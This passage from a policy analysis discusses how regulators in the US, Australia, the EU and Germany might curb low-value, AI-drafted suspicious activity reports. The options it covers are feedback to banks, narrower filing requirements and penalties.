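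FDD's proposed remedy goes too far, however. Its suggested wording would let examiners criticise a bank for failing to report certain kinds of transaction even if nothing else was wrong with its programme. These include anything consistent with the patterns in FinCEN's guidance, which is a very broad category. A bank would then have good reason to report every case that looked even slightly similar, and an AI drafter would make this easy. FDD's explanation of the wording is more sensible, because under it examiners would first ask whether the bank had reasonably designed its controls to find that kind of crime.

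Nobody yet knows whether supervision would weaken. The higher bar would lower the expected penalty for a single missed case. Under Takáts's model, that could improve reporting or lead banks to stop investigating. The outcome probably depends on whether anyone measures how many cases a bank misses. If someone does, a bank can't safely ignore missed cases, even when no single one would lead to a penalty.

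### Fewer reports of little value

Regulators could also ask for fewer reports. AUSTRAC, which warned banks about low-quality AI-written reports, has offered the Australian government to reduce the number of reports with little intelligence value. In the United States, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked FinCEN to clarify which SARs it doesn't need and to write the October answers into the final rule. The committee also wants banks to file fewer SARs on types of transactions that rarely lead to law enforcement action.

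An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on how well anyone writes. If the authorities stop asking for a type of report, nobody can flood them with it by following the rules. AUSTRAC's offer would change what firms send, while FinCEN's April proposal would change how examiners assess their programmes.

It is hard to know which reports to drop. A category of reports may seem useless only because nobody has traced its results. A category can also be too broad. Excusing banks from reporting structuring would remove many weak reports, but it might also remove the only report on Calder.

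### Telling banks which reports helped

In a 2020 law, Congress called for more routine feedback between banks, regulators and law enforcement. FinCEN's proposal would let banks use such feedback to assess their risks, but it wouldn't require anyone to provide it. Under the House committee's request, banks would learn which types of report the authorities don't want, but not whether their own reports had helped.

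The most specific American proposal, from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, would give examiners feedback on a bank's SARs before an examination, including how law enforcement had used them and any signs of defensive filing. A bank whose narratives always passed quality control but were rarely opened by investigators would then look much worse than it does now.

These figures would need careful interpretation, since a SAR that nobody has opened may become useful years later. The feedback would go to examiners, so a bank could use it to improve its drafter only if the examiners passed it on.

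European Union law goes further. The 2024 anti-money-laundering directive, which member states must put into effect by July 2027, requires financial intelligence units to give firms feedback on their reports at least once a year. The feedback must cover the quality of the information, the timing, the description of the suspicion and the supporting documents. Units can give it to a group of firms at once and don't have to address each report. The feedback should help firms write clearer SARs, but a unit could cover all four points without revealing whether any report had led to a case.

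The EU's matching regulation also covers AI, but its AI provisions concern decisions about customers, not the wording of SARs. For example, a firm may use AI in deciding whether to accept or keep a customer, as long as a person is meaningfully involved. Green's work on human oversight suggests that the value of this safeguard depends on whether the person has the time and information to disagree.

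### Penalties for poor reports

None of these American proposals would directly penalise a bank for filing a poor SAR. Under FinCEN's proposal, the director might give less credit to a bank that sent mostly useless reports, but only if the bank already faced action for something else. An examiner might criticise a bank that showed FDD's signs of defensive filing, but FDD's letter doesn't propose a penalty. The exception is Germany's BaFin, which penalised a payment firm in 2025 for sending unsubstantiated reports.

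A general penalty for poor reports could easily make the problem with AI drafters worse. If examiners judged quality by reading the narratives, banks would ask for drafts that read even better. A penalty for false statements about the bank's own work would be harder to avoid through good writing. An examiner can open the search log and find out whether the bank reviewed the related accounts, even though they can't tell whether Calder is a launderer.
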